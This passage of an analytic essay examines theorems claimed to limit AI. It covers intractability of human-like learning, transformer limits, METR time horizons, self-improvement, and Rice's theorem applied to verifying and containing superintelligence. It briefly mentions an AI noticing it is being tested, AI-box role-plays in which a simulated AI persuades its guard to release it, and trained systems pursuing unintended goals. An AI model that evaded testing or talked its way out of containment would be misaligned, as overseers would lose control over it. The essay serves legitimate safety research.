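Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from the theorem that any AI built within the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even a single broad human ability such as language or reasoning. They therefore reject claims that AGI is inevitable in the near future. They expect current systems to be wrong in exponentially many situations, however impressive they seem, and call them "decoys". They think anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough.

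They also argue that building a mind piece by piece would not avoid the problem. If engineers could quickly make models of the separate abilities and then quickly combine them, they would have a fast way to solve AI-by-Learning, which the theorem rules out. This extension relies on the theorem, so it holds only if the theorem applies to human behaviour.

### Guerzhoy's objection

The computer scientist Guerzhoy (2024) disputes that application in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*. In the proof, the learning method receives samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which can have almost any pattern. The proof therefore assumes a method that works for any distribution *D*, as the appendix to the 2024 paper states. But Dr. Ingenia was supposed to learn from one particular distribution, that of human behaviour.

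Human behaviour is highly structured. What people see contains edges, surfaces and objects, and their chess moves follow the rules. A method could exploit such regularities to learn human behaviour and still fail on the samples in Perfect-vs-Chance. In that case step 2 does not hold and there is no contradiction. Guerzhoy accepts that the proof can work if *D* may be any distribution, but then it shows only that some functions are impossible to learn quickly, which computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984.

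The objection undermines the claim that Dr. Ingenia's task sets a lower limit on the difficulty of the real one. Perfect data and a low pass mark make the task easier, but it also has to be solved for every distribution, a requirement that makes it much harder and that no real engineer has to meet.

Guerzhoy's counterexample replaces "human-like AI" in the proof with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs used to train and test image recognition. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would then establish that learning to recognise these images is intractable, but neural networks have done it well since 2012. One might answer that ImageNet has a fixed size, whereas intractability concerns what happens as *n* grows, but this would weaken the original argument just as much, because people also deal with situations of limited complexity during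 limited lives.

### What a repaired proof would need

Guerzhoy sees two main barriers to repairing the proof, though he doesn't claim that repair is impossible. One is that a proof about human-like behaviour needs a mathematical definition of that behaviour. Nobody has an equation for the distribution of human behaviour, and without one, nobody can prove that the distribution contains a known hard problem.

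The other barrier is that every learning method has an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some patterns to others. By the no free lunch theorems, no bias is best on average over all problems, but the right one can make a particular problem easy. Convolutional neural networks, for example, detect the same small features everywhere in an image, which suits photographs because an object can appear in any part of the picture. A repaired proof would have to show that no bias suits human behaviour. Guerzhoy allows that people may never find a suitable bias, and argues only that nobody has proved it mathematically impossible to find one. He also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that AGI isn't provably inevitable.

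In *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, the complexity theorist Fortnow suggests more generally that models cope with hard problems through probability. A model that can't work out the next symbol of a well-encrypted message can still learn that every symbol is about equally likely. That gives it a nearly perfect description of what the messages look like, even though it can't decrypt them. A description of this kind is enough for many purposes, such as estimating how often a rare accident will happen.

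### What van Rooij and colleagues can say in reply

One possible answer draws on the 2024 paper, in which van Rooij and colleagues point out that a person with pen and paper can in principle compute anything computable. If so, human behaviour includes the results of running all sorts of programs, and some of those results may be as hard to learn as the samples in Perfect-vs-Chance.

Guerzhoy finds this answer incomplete. People who run a long algorithm write down intermediate steps, and seeing those steps makes a learner's job much easier. If a proof assumes the data leaves them out, the problem may become unnatural. For example, nobody can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key as long as the message, but no one would count that as a failure of intelligence. People may also only ever run algorithms that resemble known ones, whose code a learner could find in its training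 data.

Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch online journal about language and literature, summarised the theorem after a talk by van Rooij. According to the summary, learning a model of human cognition is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This is more careful than claiming that AGI is infeasible, because engineers make additional assumptions whenever they choose a design.

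In 2026, van Rooij and Olivia Guest repeated the theorem and its implications in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, which warns psychologists against treating AI systems as theories of the mind. Radboud University reported van Rooij's view that AI can never be trained to have human-level cognition. This is a stronger claim than the 2024 paper made about the next few decades. The theorem concerns an arbitrary distribution, and repeating it does not show that the result holds for the human one.

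The university's announcement compares AI models to tide tables, which people used to predict tides long before they knew what caused them. This is a sensible warning to psychologists that a model can predict something without explaining it. But for someone worried about danger, the comparison is a reason for concern, because an invading fleet can use a tide table without knowing what causes tides.

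Even a repaired theorem would cover only imitating people. AI companies also train models by rewarding them for results, such as a program that passes its tests or a proof that a computer verifies. A system trained this way might be better than people at the task and still fail Dr. Ingenia's standard, because it acts very differently from any human.

### Sorting the sceptics by the limit they invoke

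Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, applies the theory of computation to a wider range of arguments. He asks what each one implies about a machine that produces language as well as people do, and sorts the answers into five categories:

| Limit | What the sceptic claims about human-level language |
|---|---|
| Computability | No Turing machine can produce it |
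| Complexity | A Turing machine could produce it, but not in a realistic amount of time |
| Learnability | A fast program exists, but language models can't learn it from a feasible amount of data |
| Capacity | Language models can't represent what producing it requires |
| Category error | Producing it is not a computational process at all |

He further divides the computability and complexity categories by whether the sceptic claims that the limit exists, which needs a proof, or only that it may exist, which is a conjecture.

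Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem belongs under computability, while Guerzhoy places Fodor's argument from the frame problem under complexity. The frame problem is the difficulty of working out which of one's many beliefs a new event affects without checking them all. Fodor doesn't claim that people always solve this problem exactly, so his argument counts as a "may" argument.

Guerzhoy reads the comparison of language models to "stochastic parrots" as a claim about capacity. Emily Bender and colleagues, who coined the phrase in 2021, often likened the models to n-grams, which predict the next word from a fixed number of preceding words. An n-gram can't add arbitrarily long numbers, because the relevant digits may lie too far back. If language models had the same limit, no amount of training would teach them to do it.

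Yann LeCun has argued that intelligence needs a model of how the world works and that language models lack one. Guerzhoy treats this as a claim about whether language models can learn such a mechanism from text, rather than about their capacity, because a large enough neural network can represent almost any mechanism. He finds that a surprisingly large number of arguments are really about learnability. This is partly a result of his method, since he decided in advance to read claims about missing mechanisms as claims about learning.

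Claims about learnability can be tested. In 2020 Bender and Alexander Koller predicted that no model trained only on text could complete the phrase "Three plus five equals". OpenAI's GPT-3 could do such sums the same year. Guerzhoy notes two possible explanations: the models had not yet reached the limits of what more data and computing power could do, or they can learn something like a model of the world from text alone.

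Guerzhoy also argues that sceptics who believe in P ≠ NP may be assuming what they need to prove. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced creatures that talk. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He thinks it is more reasonable to doubt P ≠ NP than to believe in such a coincidence.

He doesn't mention that evolution may have solved an easy case of a problem that is hard in general, though his own rebuttal of van Rooij suggests this possibility. It would require neither P = NP nor astonishing luck. Van Rooij could also reply that evolution had billions of years and a whole planet to work with, but nobody has proved that engineers need as long as evolution did.

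### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Claims about capacity can be made more exact for particular designs. Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass a text through a fixed number of layers to choose the next word fragment. Each layer processes all positions in the text at the same time, but the layers run one after another. A network with 80 layers therefore performs about 80 successive rounds of work, however long the text is.

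The network's fixed number of layers limits what it can do in a single pass. Suppose someone arranges five different cups in a row and reads out a long list of swaps. The obvious way to find the final order is to carry out the swaps one at a time, but a long enough list has more swaps than the network has layers. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that transformers with realistic numerical precision can do no more in one pass than certain circuits of fixed depth. If a widely believed conjecture about these circuits is true, no such transformer can solve the cup problem in one pass for lists of every length.

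A model can get around the limit by writing down intermediate results, using its output as a Turing machine uses its tape. If it writes the new order of the cups after each swap, each pass only has to handle one swap, and the text carries the result to the next pass. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024) that transformers allowed to write a polynomial number of intermediate steps can solve exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time.

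The proof shows what some setting of the network's parameters could do, but training may not find that setting. Writing also takes time, and a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Tools remove some of these difficulties. A model that can run programs can follow a million swaps reliably with a few lines of code, and it can use a file to store results that no longer fit in the text it can read at once.

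### Whether language models must hallucinate on hard tasks

Varin Sikka and Vishal Sikka's *Hallucination Stations* (2025) uses a similar limit to argue that language models are unreliable for complex work. They observe that the computation in one pass grows roughly with the square of the length *N* of the text, but some tasks need more. For example, the schoolbook method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about *n*³ multiplications. The Sikkas conclude that if a prompt contains a task that needs *n*³ steps or more, the model will unavoidably hallucinate, meaning it will give a false answer. They also argue that AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions, can't reliably check solutions to such tasks.

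These arguments rely on the time hierarchy theorem, which guarantees only that some problems can be solved with more time but not with less. It doesn't imply that a machine restricted to *N*² steps fails on every task for which the usual method takes *n*³. The comparison also concerns how the number of steps grows with input size, so it doesn't settle what happens at the sizes people use. Multiplying two 100-by-100 matrices takes about 2 million operations. A model with 49 billion active parameters performs tens of thousands of times as many operations for a single word fragment, though in a fixed pattern that may not suit the task.

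A bigger problem for the argument is that models write more than one fragment. The total computation is the work of one pass multiplied by the number of passes, so a model that writes *n*³ fragments can take *n*³ steps. The Sikkas anticipate this objection and reply that each pass of a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, has the same limit, and that the models' allowance for such steps is far too small for many complex tasks. The limit on each pass is real, but it doesn't limit the total computation over many passes. Their point about the allowance is a reasonable warning to anyone who uses these systems today, but companies can raise the allowance, so it isn't a mathematical limit on language models.

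Checking an answer can also take far fewer steps than finding it. In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds discovered a way to check whether a table *C* is the product of two *n*-by-*n* tables *A* and *B*. The method multiplies a random column of 0s and 1s by *B* and then by *A*, and compares the result with *C* times the same column. This takes only about *n*² steps. If *C* is wrong, the test detects it at least half the time, so 20 repetitions miss an error less than once in a million. No short check is known for some other tasks, such as confirming that a delivery route is the shortest possible.

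Finally, a model that can't do a calculation itself can run a program or output "I don't know" instead of a false answer. People can't multiply large tables of numbers in their heads either, but engineers can still design bridges. The Sikkas accept that combining language models with other components can reduce the problem.

### How long a task current models can finish

All these arguments imply that learned systems should run into trouble as tasks get longer and more complex. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has measured something close to this. It records how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task that each model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (January 2026) gave these lengths:

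- 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023
- 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet
- 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025
- 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5

The length of the tasks that frontier AI models can complete had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (May 2026) estimated this length at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

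METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and a correction it made in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The figures are for tasks that models complete half the time, and the lengths at which they succeed 80% of the time are much shorter. Most of the tasks are self-contained and have a clear measure of success, unlike much of what people do at work.

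The measurements count against the prediction that models would soon stop improving on longer tasks. They are weaker evidence about van Rooij's theorem, which concerns behaving like a person, because METR records whether a model finishes a task, not how humanlike its methods are. They also do not show that progress takes little computing power. Companies have used rapidly growing amounts of it to train these models, and steady progress from exponentially growing resources is roughly what one would expect if the underlying problem were hard. If it is, progress could slow when the resources stop growing so fast, which might happen well short of human-level intelligence or well beyond it.

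### Complexity and runaway self-improvement

Walsh points out that even exponential improvement is too slow for some problems, and designing better AI may be one of these problems. If the difficulty of designing a better AI grows faster than the designers' abilities, progress will slow down instead of accelerating.

A simple model makes this precise. Suppose that a machine at level *n* works *n* times as fast as one at level 1, which does one unit of work a year. How long it takes to climb from level 1 to level 20 depends on how much work each further level requires:

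| Work needed to get from level *n* to the next | Time to reach level 20 |
|---|---|
| 1 unit at every level | 3.5 years |
| *n* units | 19 years |
| *n*² units | 190 years |
| 2ⁿ units | about 59,000 years |

In the top row, each step is quicker than the one before, which is the runaway process people fear. In the second row, progress is steady. In the others it slows down, and when difficulty grows exponentially, it practically stops.

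The argument is valid if the difficulty grows that fast, but complexity theory doesn't show that it does. Designing the best possible AI may well be intractable, but a machine can improve itself with any design better than its present one. NP-hardness also concerns the worst cases, and the cases found in practice may be easier.

The travelling salesman problem shows how large the difference can be. The task is to find the shortest round trip through a given set of points, and it is NP-hard. Comparing all possible trips becomes hopeless at a few dozen points. Yet in 2006 David Applegate and colleagues proved that they had the shortest trip through 85,900 points, in a problem from computer chip manufacturing. For larger sets, programs routinely find trips at most a few per cent longer than the shortest, which is good enough for a delivery company.

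For some NP-hard problems, even finding an approximate answer is NP-hard, and van Rooij and colleagues designed AI-by-Learning so that even doing slightly better than chance is hard. The reply therefore needs evidence that designing AI resembles the travelling salesman problem in practice. The steady improvement of AI systems is some evidence of this, though people and growing budgets have driven most of that improvement.

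Small gains in ability can also have large effects. Someone with a 51% chance of winning each even-money bet has hardly any advantage in a single bet, but after 10,000 bets of the same size, they have about a 98% chance of being ahead. A machine that made slightly better decisions than its rivals in thousands of trades or cyberattacks could end up far ahead of them without solving any intractable problem.

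Even the bottom row of the table is only partly reassuring, because the levels are arbitrary units and the mathematics doesn't determine which level is dangerous. If level 3 were enough to overpower human defences, a process that stalled at level 10 could already overpower them. Ruling out a runaway process would still be good news, because slower progress gives people more time to notice and respond to problems.

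## The argument that no test can recognise every unsafe program

Slower progress would be most useful if people could use the extra time to check each new machine before switching it on. Some researchers argue that computability theory rules out any general method for such checks. They see unsolvable problems as a reason for concern because these problems limit the people who inspect an AI, whereas most of the sceptics discussed so far are reassured by the limits the same problems place on the AI itself.

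### Rice's theorem

The argument rests on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. A program computes a partial function, because it may give an output for some inputs and run forever on others. A property of such functions is trivial if every computable partial function has it or none does. By Rice's theorem, as stated in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024), a property of computable partial functions is decidable if and only if it is trivial. So if some programs compute functions with a certain property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether the function it computes has that property.

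The theorem covers what a program computes, not how it is written. For example, an algorithm can check whether a Turing machine has ten states by counting them, even though this property, like those the theorem covers, holds for some machines and not others.

The proof shows that a checker for any non-trivial property would solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose that some checker decides a non-trivial property. Consider a program that runs forever on every input, and assume that its function lacks the property. (If it has the property, use the opposite property instead, since a checker for one also works for the other.)
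2. Because the property is non-trivial, some program G computes a function that has it.
3. Take any program P and any input *x*. Write a new program Q that, given an input *y*, runs P on *x*, ignores the result, and then runs G on *y*.
4. If P stops on *x*, then Q computes the same function as G, which has the property. If P never stops on *x*, then Q never gets as far as G. It runs forever on every input, so its function lacks the property.
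5. The checker's answer about Q therefore reveals whether P stops on *x*. No algorithm can do this for every P and *x*, so the checker cannot exist.

Nobody has to run Q, because the checker only reads Q's text. The proof applies to safety if the property is "sometimes outputs a harmful command" and G is a program that outputs one.

### The harming problem

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues gave a proof of this kind for advanced AI. In a revised version, published in a journal as *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), they imagine a superintelligence locked in a perfectly secure box, where experts can test it, and ask whether the experts could ever verify that it is safe to let out.

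They model the superintelligence as a program R that receives data D about the state of the world and acts on the world according to its output. The harming problem is to compute a function Harm(R, D), which is true if running R on D will harm humans and false otherwise. A control strategy uses the answer to block the harmful runs and allow the rest. The proof that no algorithm computes Harm is short:

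1. Suppose that an algorithm for Harm always finishes and is always right.
2. Write a program called HaltHarm, whose data consist of a Turing machine T and an input I. It runs T on I in isolation, where T can't affect anything. If T stops, HaltHarm then carries out an operation that harms people.
3. HaltHarm harms people if and only if T stops on I.
4. So Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) is true exactly when T stops on I, and the algorithm solves the halting problem, which is impossible.

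By the Church-Turing thesis, no effective method computes Harm either, so a committee of experts working through a checklist could not do it.

HaltHarm is one fixed program, and only its data change. To extend their argument from HaltHarm to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, that the data it receives may include any program and input, and that it has at least one harmful operation available. Such a machine could do whatever HaltHarm does, so they conclude that the containment problem is uncomputable.

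The proof is correct, but it doesn't depend on intelligence, since HaltHarm has none. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people already run billions of programs without a formal guarantee of safety, and that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war. People are still confident, for all practical purposes, that it won't. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that this confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. They may well be right, but the theorem applies equally to the phone, so the reasons must come from what a superintelligence could do, such as noticing that someone is testing it.

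They also compare the harming problem with the busy beaver. They argue that if mathematicians struggle to analyse Turing machines with five or six states, inspecting a superintelligent machine should be harder still. But a program's length doesn't reliably indicate how hard it is to analyse. Nobody knows whether Antihydra, a Turing machine with six states, stops. Yet in 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a computer-checked proof that seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires.

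### Accepting false alarms

Alfonseca and colleagues define a control strategy as one that blocks every harmful run and allows every harmless one. The first requirement is easy to meet alone, because a gate can simply block everything. A more useful gate could approve a program only if it contained no operation capable of harm, or if someone supplied a valid proof that the program never carried out such an operation. This gate would reject HaltHarm, even though HaltHarm is harmless whenever T runs forever, but few people would need to run that program.

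Any gate that always gives a verdict and never approves a harmful program must reject infinitely many harmless ones, for the same reason that any method for the halting problem that always finishes must fail in infinitely many cases. In the journal version, Alfonseca and colleagues correctly write that, at best, people will have to live with an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when judging whether a machine is harmful, but all the errors can be false alarms.

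False alarms are a problem, since a test that rejects every useful program is useless. How serious the problem would be depends on which programs people want to run and how good they are at proving things about those programs.

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that formal verification, the use of mathematics to prove that a program meets a specification, works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those for scheduling trains. They consider it unusable for a superintelligence, which would be written in a language that can express any program and would take in the state of the world. However, Klein and colleagues verified a program written mostly in C, a general-purpose language, so the language is not the obstacle. The breadth of the inputs is a more serious difficulty, because a proof about a train timetable can ignore nearly everything that happens in the world.

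### Arbitrary programs and chosen ones

Many press reports presented the 2021 paper as proof that nobody can design a complex AI system without unintended consequences. That February, researchers at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published a reply, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*. It accepts the mathematics but points out that the result concerns a procedure that must work for every program, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is entirely predictable. Similarly, mathematicians can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement.

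CSER recognise that Alfonseca and colleagues try to close this gap by assuming that a superintelligence may run any program, but reply that engineers could build an AI that runs only some programs. An AI that ran programs indiscriminately would hardly count as superintelligent, since a sensible one would choose programs likely to finish and to help with its task. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program in principle, but nobody concludes from this that people are unpredictable in principle.

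This answers the claim that computability rules out safe AI. CSER are less convincing when they add that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. A beginner could write a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) and stops if it finds one. Nobody knows whether it would stop. Engineers can avoid relying on such a program only if they notice that its behaviour depends on an unsolved problem.

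A more important limitation is that engineers train today's AI systems instead of writing them line by line. Fox quotes Stuart Russell's remark that if we were given a highly intelligent machine and had to work out how to control it, "we would be toast". Russell adds that this fortunately isn't our task, because people decide what to build. Fox agrees in theory but worries that deep learning is eroding this advantage, since its products are so opaque that they might as well have come from outer space. Rice's theorem does not imply that a trained network is impossible to verify. But CSER's examples are programs that people designed to be understood, so they give little reason to think that verifying a trained network will be easy. CSER themselves warn that complex programs can have unintended consequences and that this is a great potential source of risk.

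*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses the same mathematics, the theorems of Gödel and Turing, to argue more broadly that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably. But software that runs any program its user types in is just as expressive, and people can predict what it will do with most of the programs they give it.

In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy argues that advanced AI can't be fully controlled, using evidence from several fields besides computability. The word "fully" matters because partial control may be enough. Yuan (2021) reports in Synced, a technology news site, that Alfonseca is also pessimistic about controlling AGI and asks whether it is possible to control a human being in all circumstances. It isn't possible, but societies get by without such control because one person can usually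 do only limited damage. The comparison is worrying only if an AGI would have much more power than a person, which doesn't follow from the theorem.

### What a machine does and how it does it

Fox makes a different objection to Alfonseca and colleagues, that Rice's theorem may not apply to the traits people care about. He calls a trait *semantic* if it depends only on the function a program computes, so any two programs that give the same outputs for the same inputs share all their semantic traits. All other traits are *syntactic*. By Rice's theorem, every non-trivial semantic trait is undecidable, but the theorem doesn't settle whether any given syntactic trait is undecidable.

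Alfonseca and colleagues treat containment as semantic because they count a machine as contained if it never produces a harmful output. Fox argues that this definition misses leaks that occur while a program runs. Suppose a program is changed so that it writes a secret into its memory and erases it before producing the same harmless output. Anyone watching the memory could read the secret. Both versions compute the same function, but only the changed one leaks the secret, so containment is syntactic if it includes preventing such leaks.

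Speed matters too. Fox imagines an autonomous bus carrying twenty schoolchildren that has less than a second to choose between going over a cliff, hitting a cyclist and hitting a car. A program that takes an hour to find the right answer is useless here, even if it computes the same function as a fast one. Fox conjectures that intelligence, superintelligence and morality all require a machine to work within some time limit. Any non-trivial trait with such a limit is syntactic, because one can always slow a program down without changing its outputs.

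Fox concludes that whether an algorithm could recognise contained or moral machines remains an open question. This conclusion is modest, since a trait that Rice's theorem doesn't cover may be undecidable for another reason. Consider the trait of never causing harm and having an even number of lines. It is syntactic, because adding a line that does nothing can change whether a program has it. But anyone with a checker for this trait could add such a line to every program with an odd number of lines, and so test all programs for harm. The trait is therefore as undecidable as harmlessness. Fox acknowledges that being syntactic is not enough to make a trait decidable.

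He also suspects that containment is undecidable after all. His evidence includes role-playing experiments in which someone playing an AI persuaded the person guarding it to let it out. These experiments are evidence that human guards are fallible, which matters for safety, but they have no bearing on whether an algorithm can decide containment.

### Machines that always halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no algorithm can check arbitrary AI systems, and propose building systems that don't need such a check. A revised version of their paper appeared in a journal as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). They assume that a *judge* already exists, a program that takes an input and the AI's output and determines whether the output is acceptable. They call an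 AI aligned if the judge would accept its output for every input.

Their method is to start from a finite set of simple models and operations, prove that each has the desired property, and combine them only in ways that preserve it. Similarly, adding even numbers always gives an even number, so there is no need to check each result. One can build any number of systems this way, and each is guaranteed to have the property.

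Programs that always halt can be run one after another, and the combined program will also halt. Each layer of a standard neural network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations, so the network always finishes, however many layers it has. If its inputs have a fixed length of *L* bits, one could in principle run it on all 2 to the power *L* of them and show each output to the judge. This makes alignment decidable but impractical to check. A black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits, so there are about 10 to the power 236 such pictures.

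As an easier method, Melo and colleagues suggest running the judge on each output as it appears and replacing any output it rejects with a harmless stock answer. The combined system then satisfies the judge by construction. This works if the model and the judge both always halt and a harmless answer exists for every input.

Loops can break the guarantee. A language model normally generates text until it produces an end marker, which it may never do, so developers impose a maximum length. But an agent may call the model repeatedly, so Melo and colleagues want the whole system to have a counter, or some similar mechanism, that forces it into a final state it cannot leave, whatever input it receives. They also suggest training the system with a penalty for running past its deadline that is larger than any reward it could earn. This is less reliable than a counter because a trained system may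 not pursue the goal it was trained on, which is the problem they set out to solve.

Melo and colleagues claim that making halting decidable makes alignment decidable as well. This is true only if the number of possible inputs is also limited. Take any program T, and write another program that, given an input of *n* symbols, runs T for *n* steps. It outputs something harmful if T has halted by then and something harmless otherwise. The new program always halts quickly, but it is safe for every input if and only if T never halts. An algorithm that could recognise all the safe programs among those that always halt would therefore solve the halting problem. The example also shows that a time limit of the kind Fox has in mind need not make a trait decidable. Alignment is decidable for Melo and colleagues' own designs because their inputs have a fixed length, or a counter limits how much input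 the system can read, which leaves a finite number of cases.

Melo and colleagues stress that a system which always halts may still be misaligned, since it can do damage before it stops. Their filter could also be used to build a provably harmful system. It is also unclear whether combining aligned programs produces an aligned program, in the way that combining halting programs produces one that halts. A program that looks up where someone lives may be harmless, and so may one that finds out when they are on holiday, but the two together would be very useful to a burglar.

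The proposal depends most on the judge. Melo and colleagues say that defining it is the main practical difficulty, and their method doesn't help with it. The judge would have to be a program that captures human values and gives a definite verdict on any output, including advice whose effects depend on who follows it. If it accepts a harmful output, the system will be provably aligned by their definition and still cause harm.

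### Halting with finite memory

Every real computer has a finite memory, so the halting problem for any one of them is decidable in principle. A machine with *n* bits of memory, counting everything that can affect its next step, has at most 2ⁿ states. Suppose it receives no input while it runs and uses no randomness, so its state determines what it does next. If it hasn't stopped after 2ⁿ steps, it must have been in some state twice, and it will repeat the same loop forever. Running it for 2ⁿ steps therefore shows whether it ever halts, and whether it ever carries out an operation that someone has labelled harmful.

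The number of steps soon becomes impractically large as memory grows. For 80 bits it is about 10²⁴, which a supercomputer performing 10¹⁸ steps a second could complete in two weeks. Melo and colleagues suggest that roughly this many steps is the limit of what is tractable. For 300 bits, about the memory taken up by 37 characters of plain text, it is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and the same supercomputer would need more than 10⁶⁴ years. For a gigabyte, the number of steps has about 2.4 billion digits.

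Melo and colleagues argue that checking a finite computer requires a much larger one, which requires a larger one still, and so on without end. This overstates the memory needed for this method. The checker has to store a copy of the machine's state and count up to 2 to the power *n*, which takes only about twice as much memory as the machine has, but counting that high can take too long to be practical.

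A program's running time limits verification only when every step has to be checked. Consider a program that starts with a 300-bit number and subtracts 1 until it reaches zero. It may take about 2 × 10 to the power 90 steps, so nobody could ever watch it finish. But a one-line proof shows that it will: the number gets smaller at every step and can't fall below zero. Whether anyone can verify a large system therefore depends on whether its structure allows a short enough proof, which the number of its states doesn't determine.

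Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that finite memory doesn't help with an AGI that rewrites itself. He accepts that the safety of any one finite machine is decidable, though intractable in the worst case. But a self-modifying AGI might turn into a different finite machine, so he thinks a guarantee must cover all finite machines at once. He argues that a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 makes such a guarantee impossible. For any Turing machine, one can write a logical sentence that describes a run of the machine, from start to stop, as a finite grid of times and tape squares. Some finite structure fits the description if and only if the machine stops. An algorithm that could recognise which sentences are false of every finite structure would therefore recognise which machines never stop.

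The theorem is sound, but nobody needs a guarantee that covers all finite machines. Engineers could allow an AI to make only those changes that come with a proof of safety, which would restrict what it can turn into. Gumbau Mezquita counts such methods as sacrifices because they give up some freedom of self-modification, a prompt verdict or an exact guarantee. He concludes that people can certify a system's lasting safety only if it has stopped developing new behaviour, at which point he no longer considers it general. That follows partly from his definition of AGI, which includes open-ended self-modification, even though humans are generally intelligent and can't rewrite their own brains at will.

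### Proofs that come with the program

Several researchers want powerful AI to run only if it has been proven safe. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable AGI. Melo and colleagues see their work as supporting this approach, which includes building AI from components with proven safety properties and running it on hardware that enforces the rules.

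Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it is safe, but a computer can easily check a proof that a particular program is safe. People could therefore let an AI they don't trust write both the program and the proof, and accept the program only if a small, well-understood checker approved the proof. An AI that couldn't find a proof would have to write a different program.

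In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues divide such a guarantee into three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that provides a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The proof is only as good as the model and the specification. For example, engineers might prove that a delivery robot never moves faster than one metre per second, assuming that its motors work as described. That speed may still be unsafe near a staircase, and the proof does not address this danger if the model leaves out staircases.

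If engineers had an oracle that correctly answered every halting question, they could ask it whether an AI of any size would ever reach a state labelled harmful, despite Rice's theorem. But someone would still have to decide which states to label. If nobody thought to label fraud, an AI that helped a fraudster would pass the test. Real engineers have no oracle, so they also have to find proofs about systems with billions of parameters. Rice's theorem doesn't show that this is impossible for the systems they choose to build, but it gives them no reason to expect that they can do it in time.
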